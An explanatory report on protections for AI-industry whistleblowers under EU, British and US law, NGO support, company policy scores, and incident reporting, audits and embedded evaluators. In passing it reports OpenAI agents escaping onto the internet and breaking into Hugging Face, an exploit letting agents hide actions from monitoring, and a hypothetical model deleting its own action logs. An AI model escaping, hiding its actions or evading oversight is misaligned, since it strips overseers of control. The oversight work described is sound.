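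The AI Office became a more powerful recipient of reports on the same day in August, because the Commission could now enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and test a model. If it finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No US or British law gives any authority comparable powers over frontier AI.

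Most of the people with the best view of frontier models work outside Europe, so EU law gives them a capable authority to report to but very little protection. A researcher in San Francisco can send evidence through the AI Office's tool, and the office can use it because American companies sell their models in Europe. But if her employer finds out and dismisses her, she would struggle to enforce a French or Irish employment right against a decision made in California. The safest course for these insiders is to stay anonymous, which makes it harder for the office to question them and for them to prove later that they were the source.

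Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her report is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered". It sets no minimum number of deaths and requires no breach of law, and workers cannot sign the right away by contract. A Google DeepMind researcher in London who tells her manager that an unreleased model is dangerous has clearer protection than most of her counterparts in California.

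An insider in Britain has fewer useful places to go outside the company. British law protects reports to listed regulators almost as strongly as internal ones, but each regulator covers its own field, such as data protection or workplace safety, and none covers AI in general. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, so it has the expertise to judge her claim, but it has no power to block a release. She could also approach someone who isn't on the list, but the law then protects her only under stricter conditions, including that the disclosure was reasonable in all the circumstances.

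### What the federal bill would change

American federal law already protects AI staff in some narrow cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover employees of listed companies if their disclosure involves securities or shareholder fraud, or a violation of SEC rules. This could help someone at Google or Meta who knows that the company lied to investors about a safety test, but not someone whose company has told investors the truth about a dangerous model. Federal criminal law also forbids retaliation, but only against people who give law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offence.

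Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 to fill the gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
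- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The bill would protect people who report something they reasonably believe to a manager, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. It wouldn't protect disclosures to the press. An employer who retaliated would have to reinstate the whistleblower, pay double the lost wages with interest, and cover other losses and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration. The bill offers no reward for information (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

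Under the bill, a whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to court, with a jury, if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. Lawyers have pointed to the bill's long, six-year limit for suing, but the first complaint would follow the procedure for aviation workers, who have 90 days to file. If courts applied that deadline, someone who waited a year to complain would be unable to sue, despite the six-year limit.

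The phrase about failing to "respond appropriately" has attracted the most criticism. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, say that it has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and would force whistleblowers to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. An employer could then cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. They overstate the burden a little, because the bill also protects a mistaken report if the whistleblower reasonably believed it. But the whistleblower would still need a reasonable belief about what the company had done, and an employee who sees only part of its safeguards may not know what it did.

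The bill also leaves out some well-placed people. Gitau and colleagues describe a researcher at an independent organisation that tests a model in partnership with its developer. She might discover that the developer has published only the flattering results. But the developer doesn't pay her, so the bill wouldn't stop it from retaliating against her. METR's investigators, who examined the logs of the Hugging Face attack, may have been in a similar position.

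Narrow wording in whistleblower law has had large effects before. According to Gitau and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Department of Labor's strict reading of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. Many failed because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary of a listed company and not the listed company itself, and Congress had to amend the law.

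The bill also leaves a growing gap because it covers violations of federal law but not of state law, and the states have written most of the AI rules. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 that involved no wider danger would have to rely on California law alone.

### Broad support, no vote

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has had more varied backing than most AI proposals. Its five original co-sponsors in the Senate were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Coons supported it because he worried that technology companies know much more than regulators about the risks of their products, according to Senator Coons's office (2025). Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican who has written much of the House's AI legislation, co-sponsored a matching bill there. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator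 Grassley's office, describes a letter from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill.

LawAI suggests that whistleblower laws appeal to both parties because they place little burden on companies and because Republicans have become more suspicious of large technology firms. The laws also don't settle what AI companies should have to do, the question that divides Congress.

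In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if even one senator objects. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The best remaining chance this year for Grassley's whistleblower bill is probably the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added protections for contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers independent contractors. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers were still arguing at the start of December over what else to attach to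 the defence bill, especially limits on chip exports.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. This may help the whistleblower bill, and it will make Congress more useful to report to, because Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. The Democrats who questioned OpenAI that autumn could not. Lau and colleagues say the Democrats' oversight agenda includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

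A separate bill would let the commerce secretary act on what insiders report. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would allow the secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

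It might also weaken some of insiders' current protection. The larger draft it came from, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unless Congress made an exception, SB 53's whistleblower rules could be overridden too. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. In the Senate, talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

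### One warning under three sets of laws

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer tests a model due for release in three weeks and concludes that it would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company has followed its published framework and has not lied, and some of her colleagues think its safeguards are good enough. She wants to warn the authorities.

If she works in California, section 1102.5 does not protect her, because she has no violation to report. SB 53 probably does, because assessing such risks is her job, biological weapons are on the law's list, and a virus could plausibly harm more than 50 people. She can report to the state attorney general, who could question the company but could not fine it under SB 53, since it has not broken that law. He could ask a court to block the release under California's law against unfair business practices. But the release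 would most likely go ahead, because he would have only three weeks to persuade a judge that a release that breaks no rules is unfair. The state took four months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

If she works in the company's Paris office, EU law may protect her even though nothing unlawful has happened yet. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to areas such as public health and safety. She could report that releasing the model in Europe would very likely breach that duty. If she had reasonable grounds, she would keep her protection even if officials later judged the safeguards adequate. The Directive would not protect her if she accepted that the release would comply with the Act in both letter and purpose, because she would have no breach to report.

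Her report could go to the AI Office or to a French authority. Neither could simply forbid the release in advance, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the AI Office could contact the company at once, and have the model restricted or withdrawn as soon as it went on sale in the EU. A company might well delay its European launch to avoid that, but it could still release the model in America or use it internally.

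Current US federal law helps her least. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply, since nobody has deceived investors. She can write to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with developers, or to a member of Congress, but no federal whistleblower law protects her for doing so. In California, SB 53 gives her some protection because it covers reports to federal authorities. She would still have to be careful about including trade secrets, since the federal immunity for revealing them covers only reports of suspected violations of law. No federal official has clear authority to stop the release on safety grounds.

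Grassley's bill would protect an insider who reported a danger from a model if she reasonably believed that the company had not responded appropriately to it. The bill would not give the people who read her report any new power over the model. The FRONTIER Act would give them that power if the commerce secretary agreed with her that the risk was both catastrophic and imminent. Congress would have to pass both bills for her to have federal protection and a federal official who could act in time.

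### Counting the reports

Official figures on how many AI insiders use these channels will be slow to appear. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information each year about the reports that risk staff make, starting in January 2027. The EU's Directive asks member states for annual statistics on reports to their authorities, but only where they hold the figures centrally. British regulators publish yearly totals of the disclosures they receive, but don't have to count those about AI separately. The Californian figures should be the most informative, because they will cover only frontier AI. But a low total would be hard to interpret, since SB 53 protects so few of the people who work at frontier AI companies.

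## How have NGOs and recent commentators assessed AI whistleblowing?

Several nonprofits offer free help to AI insiders who don't know which law protects them or whether their concerns are justified. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which produced many of the surveys and proposals in this debate, focuses on staff at frontier developers. Former technology entrepreneurs Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl founded it in early 2024 under the name OAISIS and run it as a project of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German support group. AIWI lists ten people on its team, three of them volunteers, and much of its work is connecting insiders with experts, lawyers and funders.

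### How AIWI helps an insider

Third Opinion is for people who aren't sure whether they have seen anything wrong. The service dates from December 2024, when OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) announced it. As AIWI now describes the process, it has four steps:

1. The insider sends a question through a secure form, anonymously and without confidential information.
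2. AIWI and the insider choose independent experts who could answer it.
3. AIWI puts the question to the experts in confidence and returns their answers through an encrypted messaging tool.
4. If the insider is still worried, AIWI helps her find a specialist lawyer and, where the law allows, introduces the experts to that lawyer.

Suppose an engineer sees a model delete the record of its own actions during a test. She could ask an expert how worrying that would be in any model, without naming hers, and might learn that a common software fault explains it. This could prevent many honest mistakes. But the expert knows only what she tells him, so he can't say whether another team has already fixed the problem. If she adds enough detail to get a precise answer, she may give away a trade secret or reveal who she is.

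Her conversations with AIWI also lack legal privilege, which usually keeps conversations between lawyer and client out of court. In its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, AIWI therefore tells people not to describe their concern when asking which organisation would suit them. A lawyer can consult technical experts under privilege, so an insider with a detailed and serious concern may do better to see a lawyer first.

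AIWI built the directory because insiders kept saying they could turn only to a journalist or a lawyer. It lists seven organisations, including Psst, which stores encrypted reports and matches similar ones so that several employees can come forward together. Matching could help a worker who has seen only part of a problem, although in a field this small she might wait a long time for a match. The Signals Network specialises in working with the media and can arrange safe housing. Whistleblower Aid represents people in sensitive jobs, and its clients have included Frances Haugen. Most of the organisations have no AI experts of their own, and AIWI tries to fill that gap.

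AIWI also advertises "defense grants", but three other organisations provide the money and decide who receives it. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* compares what each organisation covers.

| Organisation | Fees of outside lawyers | Security, mental health and living costs | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | Yes | No | AI safety, under US law |
| Psst | Limited | Yes | Technology and AI, worldwide |
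| The Signals Network | Yes | Yes, but not long-term living costs | Technology, health care, business and government, worldwide |

All three also give free legal advice. According to AIWI, legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. A grant of that size could make fighting a dismissal affordable, but would replace only a few months of a frontier engineer's pay. AIWI does not say how many AI insiders have received grants or how much they got.

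### What companies promise on paper

In July 2025 AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign, which asks AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) reports more than 30 backers, including Transparency International and the National Whistleblower Center, which has also endorsed Senator Grassley's federal bill. Another backer, Dimitrios Kafteranis, co-wrote the Coventry University essay on "regulators of last resort", so the essay is not an independent endorsement of AIWI's position.

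The campaign grades companies on three levels. At Level 0, a company says only that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including whom it protects and how investigations work. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and what share of whistleblowers later left. AIWI wants every company to reach at least Level 1.

AIWI argues that internal channels matter because most people try them first. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2021 report, in which three-quarters of award recipients had initially raised their concerns inside the company. It also says whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets and other industries are more open. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

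AIWI graded OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. All six said they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published one to AIWI's satisfaction, and none had published results. AIWI's scoreboard still showed this in June 2026, though its entry for Anthropic may be out of date, because Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy.

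AIWI grades openness but not the quality of the policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave seven developers scores out of 10 in July 2025 and compared their policies with ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the two Chinese companies, scored zero overall, and the others scored little better.

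| | Reporting channels | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | Quality checks | AI safety provisions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 3.56 |
| Anthropic | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.44 |
| Meta | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.44 |
| xAI | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 6.0 | 2.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.54 |
| ISO 37002 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 8.0 | not scored | 8.35 |

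OpenAI earned full marks for a channel that lets investigators and an anonymous whistleblower exchange messages. Meta was the only company to promise to acknowledge reports within seven days. Anthropic offered the clearest protection to staff who report a breach of its safety framework. xAI earned full marks for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports, and for protecting staff who report that the company has deceived evaluators, regulators or the public.

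None of the companies promised to tell whistleblowers within three months what had happened to their reports, and none gave them a right of appeal. Nor did any company protect whistleblowers who went to the press after every other route had failed.

The overall scores are simple averages of the five categories, but the ISO standard has a score in only four. On those four alone, Meta rises to about 3.1, close to OpenAI's 3.4, and xAI drops to 1.4. A company may have scored zero for a promise it had made only in a private document. AIWI notes that the Future of Life Institute itself complained that unpublished policies made a neutral assessment very difficult.

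### What staff say happens in practice

AIWI concedes that a public policy can be weak and that a company can ignore a strong one. OpenAI scored highest on paper, but some staff who raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Staff had begun raising these concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. One concern was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects.

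OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. In August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one of the newspaper's sources. The complaints show that staff can feel nobody acted on a warning even when it reached the board, as good whistleblowing rules require. Some of the complaints predate the policy that OpenAI published in October 2024, so those aren't evidence that the policy failed.

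Employees at Google DeepMind in London told The Washington Post that a broad non-disparagement clause stops them from speaking openly about AI's dangers. *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian account of the Post's story, reports that dozens joined a discussion group about the clause. One employee said its purpose was to intimidate people, even if Google couldn't enforce it. British law does not let an employer use a contract to remove a worker's right to make a protected report. But the Future of Life Institute gave Google a score of zero for telling staff about such protections, so an employee who relied on the company's own documents might never learn of them.

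A good score also doesn't guarantee that a company will treat an individual whistleblower well. xAI scored higher than its rivals on AI safety provisions, but a former engineer is suing the company, alleging that it fired him for his safety warnings. Outsiders could compare companies more fairly if the companies published the results that AIWI asks for at Level 2, especially how many whistleblowers complained of retaliation.

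### A model law with two concessions

In July 2026, Koch also published a guide to what governments should require, written with Abra Ganz, a policy researcher who advised on the European Union's anonymous reporting tool. It covers seven areas: which reports the law should protect, who may make them, what employers may not do in response, where people can report, what compensation whistleblowers can claim, how companies must tell staff about their rights, and what powers the agency that receives reports must have.

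Ganz and Koch recommend that the law cover "duty speech", meaning reports that someone makes as a normal part of a job. AI safety testers routinely report problems, so an employer could otherwise argue that a tester it fired was only doing their job and never blew the whistle. Ganz and Koch would also protect outside evaluators, people whom an employer wrongly suspects of whistleblowing, and whistleblowers' close relatives who work for the same company. Under their proposal, courts would presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report. Managers who retaliated could face criminal penalties, because a large company can treat damages as a business expense.

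Even this law might not have protected Tomek Korbak when OpenAI dismissed him. He said that talking to METR was his job, which fits the rule on duty speech. But the guide lists only people inside the company, public authorities and members of Congress as recipients, and METR is none of these.

Ganz and Koch concede that whistleblower protections and an agency with the power to act are "equally important". They want the agency to have technical experts, independent investigators and a duty to publish how many reports it received and what came of them. Jennifer Gibson, then legal director of The Signals Network, made the converse point in early 2024 in *A.I. regulations doomed to fail without whistleblower protections*, writing that governments that regulate AI without protecting whistleblowers will be "regulating in the dark". Both arguments hold, but in the United States the main gap is now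 the agency, because no federal official has clear authority to stop a dangerous release.

In a second concession, Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting public disclosure in American law. They acknowledge that international best practice protects it when the danger is urgent or grave, or when authorities persistently ignore wrongdoing, but they call such protection "unprecedented in the US". That is an overstatement, since Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief who spoke to The Washington Post, won her job back under the federal law that protects government employees. A safer claim is that American law rarely gives private-sector workers the same protection.

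Leaving out protection for leaks to newspapers is understandable as a tactic, since companies would fight hard against a bill that included it. But without a capable agency, insiders who followed the guide's approach would report to officials who may be unable to help, and would be unprotected if they then went to the press. Publicity also produced most of the results that AIWI claims for technology whistleblowers. Legislators who follow the guide therefore have a stronger reason to create the agency at the same time.

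### Whether pressure can replace rules

In an October 2026 essay for Fortune, Turner, Scorah and Koch argue that AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves. They base this on the timing of three events. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later OpenAI fired Korbak, its contact for one such evaluator, and two colleagues. Turner, Scorah and Koch accuse OpenAI of policing its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour.

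The sequence is damaging, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word. A company can promise to share information with evaluators and still insist on deciding which employee shares what. The two sides dispute whether the three researchers went beyond what OpenAI had authorised. The essay's stronger evidence is the incidents that OpenAI disclosed late or only after outsiders had found them, though these support its case against self-policing better than they support relying on insiders.

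Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast at the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, has more faith in pressure on AI companies. In November 2026 he called for more staff to object loudly, resign and speak in public, backed by investigative journalists and expert critics. He calls the record of such work "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort people have put into it. He attributes that record to the companies' fear of losing staff and to the many employees who want to do the right thing.

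Wiblin's best example is Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would also have overridden several state AI laws. After the text leaked and critics attacked it online, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws. The response was quick, but Wiblin says it is incomplete because the proposed changes would still not let states stop a company from training or releasing a model. He also says Anthropic had promoted the bill so privately that insiders found it hard to object. The case is therefore better evidence for leaks and outside criticism than for open dissent by staff.

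Another weakness that Wiblin's argument doesn't remove is that staff pressure works best at companies that hire people who worry about safety. Resignations can also reduce this pressure. Robert O'Callahan left Google in autumn 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. His departure may have influenced some colleagues, but he can no longer object in their meetings, and Google can replace him with someone who doesn't share his doubts.

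The two essays differ over whether voluntary change is worth having. Wiblin wants to make companies behave better now, without waiting for legislation. Turner and his co-authors think a promise that a company can drop two days later is no substitute for outside control. A concession won by pressure is better than nothing when no law applies, but the company can reverse it once the critics move on.

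### What the sceptics doubt

Some sceptics dismiss warnings from AI staff as marketing, because a product that might end the world makes its company sound very powerful. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The blogger thezvi replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies running such a campaign would not discourage their own employees from joining in. He says current staff rarely give interviews about the risk of human extinction, mainly because of cultural pressure and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He adds that the most worried people keep resigning so that they can talk.

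This is a good answer to the claim that companies stage the warnings. It doesn't show that the warnings are right, and a company could still benefit from an alarm it never wanted raised. Thezvi, who takes the danger very seriously, is also describing a pattern he has noticed. He doesn't count how many employees asked for permission and were refused.

Public warnings may also fail to change anything. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* assessed Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026, when it had more than 170 million views. William Saunders had given a Senate committee much the same warning in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma had warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026, but neither attracted comparable attention. The newsletter predicted that nobody would force AI companies to change in the next few months, because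 the House had just begun a seven-week recess and an agreement with China looked distant. But it saw some willingness among company leaders to slow down voluntarily, especially if their rivals did too.

In their November 2026 opinion piece, *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa take Coxon's warning seriously but shift attention from him to who decides when a model is too dangerous to release, who can require a pause, and why the answer should depend on companies that profit from going first. They worry that governments increasingly depend on private AI systems and that decisions about the technology are slipping out of democratic control. Relying on insiders would not restore that control, because they are also unelected.

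Transformer reports a more practical objection from executives, who fear their companies will become unmanageable if staff can release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Anthropic eventually backed California's failed 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, but criticised its whistleblower provisions in the same letter. Those provisions covered more people than the law California passed a year later, which Anthropic supported openly. This suggests that the company accepted whistleblower protections in principle but objected to how broad SB 1047's were.

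People who dislike AI regulation have been surprisingly supportive of whistleblower laws. LawAI notes that the commentators Dean Ball and Martin Casado, who usually put innovation first, reacted favourably to bills such as California's. Campaigners can take this as a sign of good sense across the political divide, but the same commentators may not support an agency that could act on what whistleblowers report.

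### What these efforts have changed

Whistleblower groups publish figures about their own work. Protect, a British charity, advises on about 3,000 cases a year. The Government Accountability Project says it has defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers in over 40 years. The Signals Network had around 40 cases in the year before its entry in AIWI's directory, a third of them in technology. Nobody outside the organisations appears to have checked these figures, and none of them shows how many clients worked on frontier AI or whether the help made AI safer. AIWI doesn't say how many people have used Third Opinion.

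AIWI's claims about famous cases are easier to check, and some credit whistleblowers with too much. It links Haugen's leak to the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, but the European Commission had proposed the Act in December 2020, nine months before the leak. It also mentions a 5% fall in Facebook's share price, but the company's services were down around the world that day. AIWI says that Daniel Kokotajlo's disclosures, the "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint about OpenAI's contracts led the company to drop its non-disparagement terms. But OpenAI had backed down before the letter appeared, so only the earlier disclosures and the press coverage can have caused the change.

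Other results are harder to dispute. Facebook paused plans for a children's version of Instagram after Haugen's leak. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced harmful pictures from innocent requests. Microsoft at first resisted his complaints, according to AIWI. After journalists, the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission took notice, the company blocked some prompts and strengthened its filters. Jones still works there. His case comes closest to what campaigners hope for, because a named employee pointed to a specific fault and the company corrected it.

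The campaign for published policies has fewer demonstrated results. OpenAI released its policy nine months before the campaign began, and AIWI has yet to record a company at Level 2. If Anthropic has now published its policy, AIWI may deserve some credit, since it had lobbied companies publicly and privately. But California was introducing requirements for internal reporting channels at the same time, which gave Anthropic another reason to work on its rules.

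AIWI's new survey of AI company staff could eventually provide better evidence. AIWI plans to publish a report on what insiders know about reporting channels and what stops them from using those channels. Because its 2025 survey drew on AIWI's own network, a better result in the new one would not prove that awareness had improved. AIWI would have to repeat the new survey with the same recruitment methods to find out whether staff are learning about their rights. It would also need evidence from the companies on what happens to staff who use those rights.

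## Could audits, incident reports or embedded evaluators do the job instead?

Outsiders have other ways to learn what happens inside an AI company that don't require an employee to risk a career. The law can require a company to report its own accidents. An auditor can compare what the company did with what it promised. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who can work in the company's offices for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's.

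### Incident reports

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a confidential summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments every three months, according to a Mondaq guide for company lawyers.

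In principle, incident reports are better than waiting for a whistleblower. The company knows more than any one employee, nobody has to defy a manager, and an official hears within days. By contrast, the public did not learn until two months after the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI staff had warned about weak monitoring.

But the company decides whether an event counts. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

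- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

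The first three categories apply only after somebody has been harmed. OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the open internet by 26 May 2026, but the escape had hurt nobody, so only the fourth category could have covered it. OpenAI could have argued that its agents had not deceived anyone or that the risk of a catastrophe was no higher than before. If the escape had been reportable, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

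The deadline is also uncertain, because it runs from when the company "discovers" an incident, and Mondaq's guide lists "discovers" among the terms the law doesn't define. An engineer might see strange network traffic weeks before the company's lawyers agree on what it was, and it is unclear which of those events would count as discovery.

A developer that hides a reportable incident breaks the law, so section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would protect any employee in the state who told the authorities. Officials may have no other way to find out. Even a prompt report only informs them, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test or a release.

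### Audits

An auditor can review a company before an accident happens. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of outside review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. A company with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance review.

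What reviewers find depends on what the company hands over. In the most basic review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads policies and organisation charts, which show how the company means to behave. In the most thorough, reviewers also interview staff and examine code and monitoring systems, so they might notice that a safeguard described in the framework was never switched on.

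State legislators have begun to write audits into law. Illinois turned to independent audits in SB 315, and in September 2026 California enacted what The Korea Times described as the first state law setting rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Such rules are useful because anyone can claim to be an auditor, but by themselves they don't require developers to hire one. A bill that six members of the US House proposed in July would require developers of the most powerful models to hire auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

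Accreditation would help with competence, though it might not remove the conflict of interest. There are very few frontier developers, so an auditor that gives one a failing report could lose much of its business. Homewood and colleagues worry that audits done under this pressure would give false reassurance. They also doubt that any single type of firm is ready for the work. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, while specialists such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI but know little about checking compliance.

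Vague promises make an auditor's job harder still. OpenAI's original safety framework, published in 2023, described its risk thresholds as "speculative". An auditor can't easily say that a company has crossed a threshold that the company is still defining.

Audits are also infrequent. Even on the more ambitious schedules that Homewood and colleagues suggest, reviews happen every 12 months, and a model can go from training to release in less time. If the auditor finds a breach, a company that commissioned the review voluntarily can choose whether to delay anything.

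### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can look for problems that no employee has noticed. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found, among other flaws, an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An insider could not have leaked this exploit if nobody at OpenAI knew about it.

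The terms of that pilot were strict. OpenAI had someone accompany both researchers on site, and the devices it issued to them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. The two organisations could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

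In October, Anthropic announced that six employees of the outside evaluator METR had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Newer partners have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

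Even METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The exclusion of architecture matters most. Architecture is an obvious trade secret, but it was also central to the safety dispute at OpenAI, where Mikita Balesni and others argued against designs that hide a model's reasoning. If Anthropic adopted such a design, its own researchers could know before METR did. METR might notice that the model had become harder to monitor but be unable to find out why.

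Evaluators also see things they can't pass on. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Readers had to trust METR's judgement of how much those passages mattered.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each agreement has its own terms. METR will first study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to subvert the people controlling them. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal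 tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

| Arrangement | People and time | Withheld from the evaluators | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | All but some of the technical staff | Broad summary only; no independent disclosure of redactions |
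| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Slack; anything OpenAI holds back for security, technical or trade-secret reasons | Confidential details; unconfirmed remarks by staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Slack; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has not pre-approved | Results about internal-only models |

These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but still welcomes the programme as a first step that nobody forced the company to take. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments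 exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to a report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

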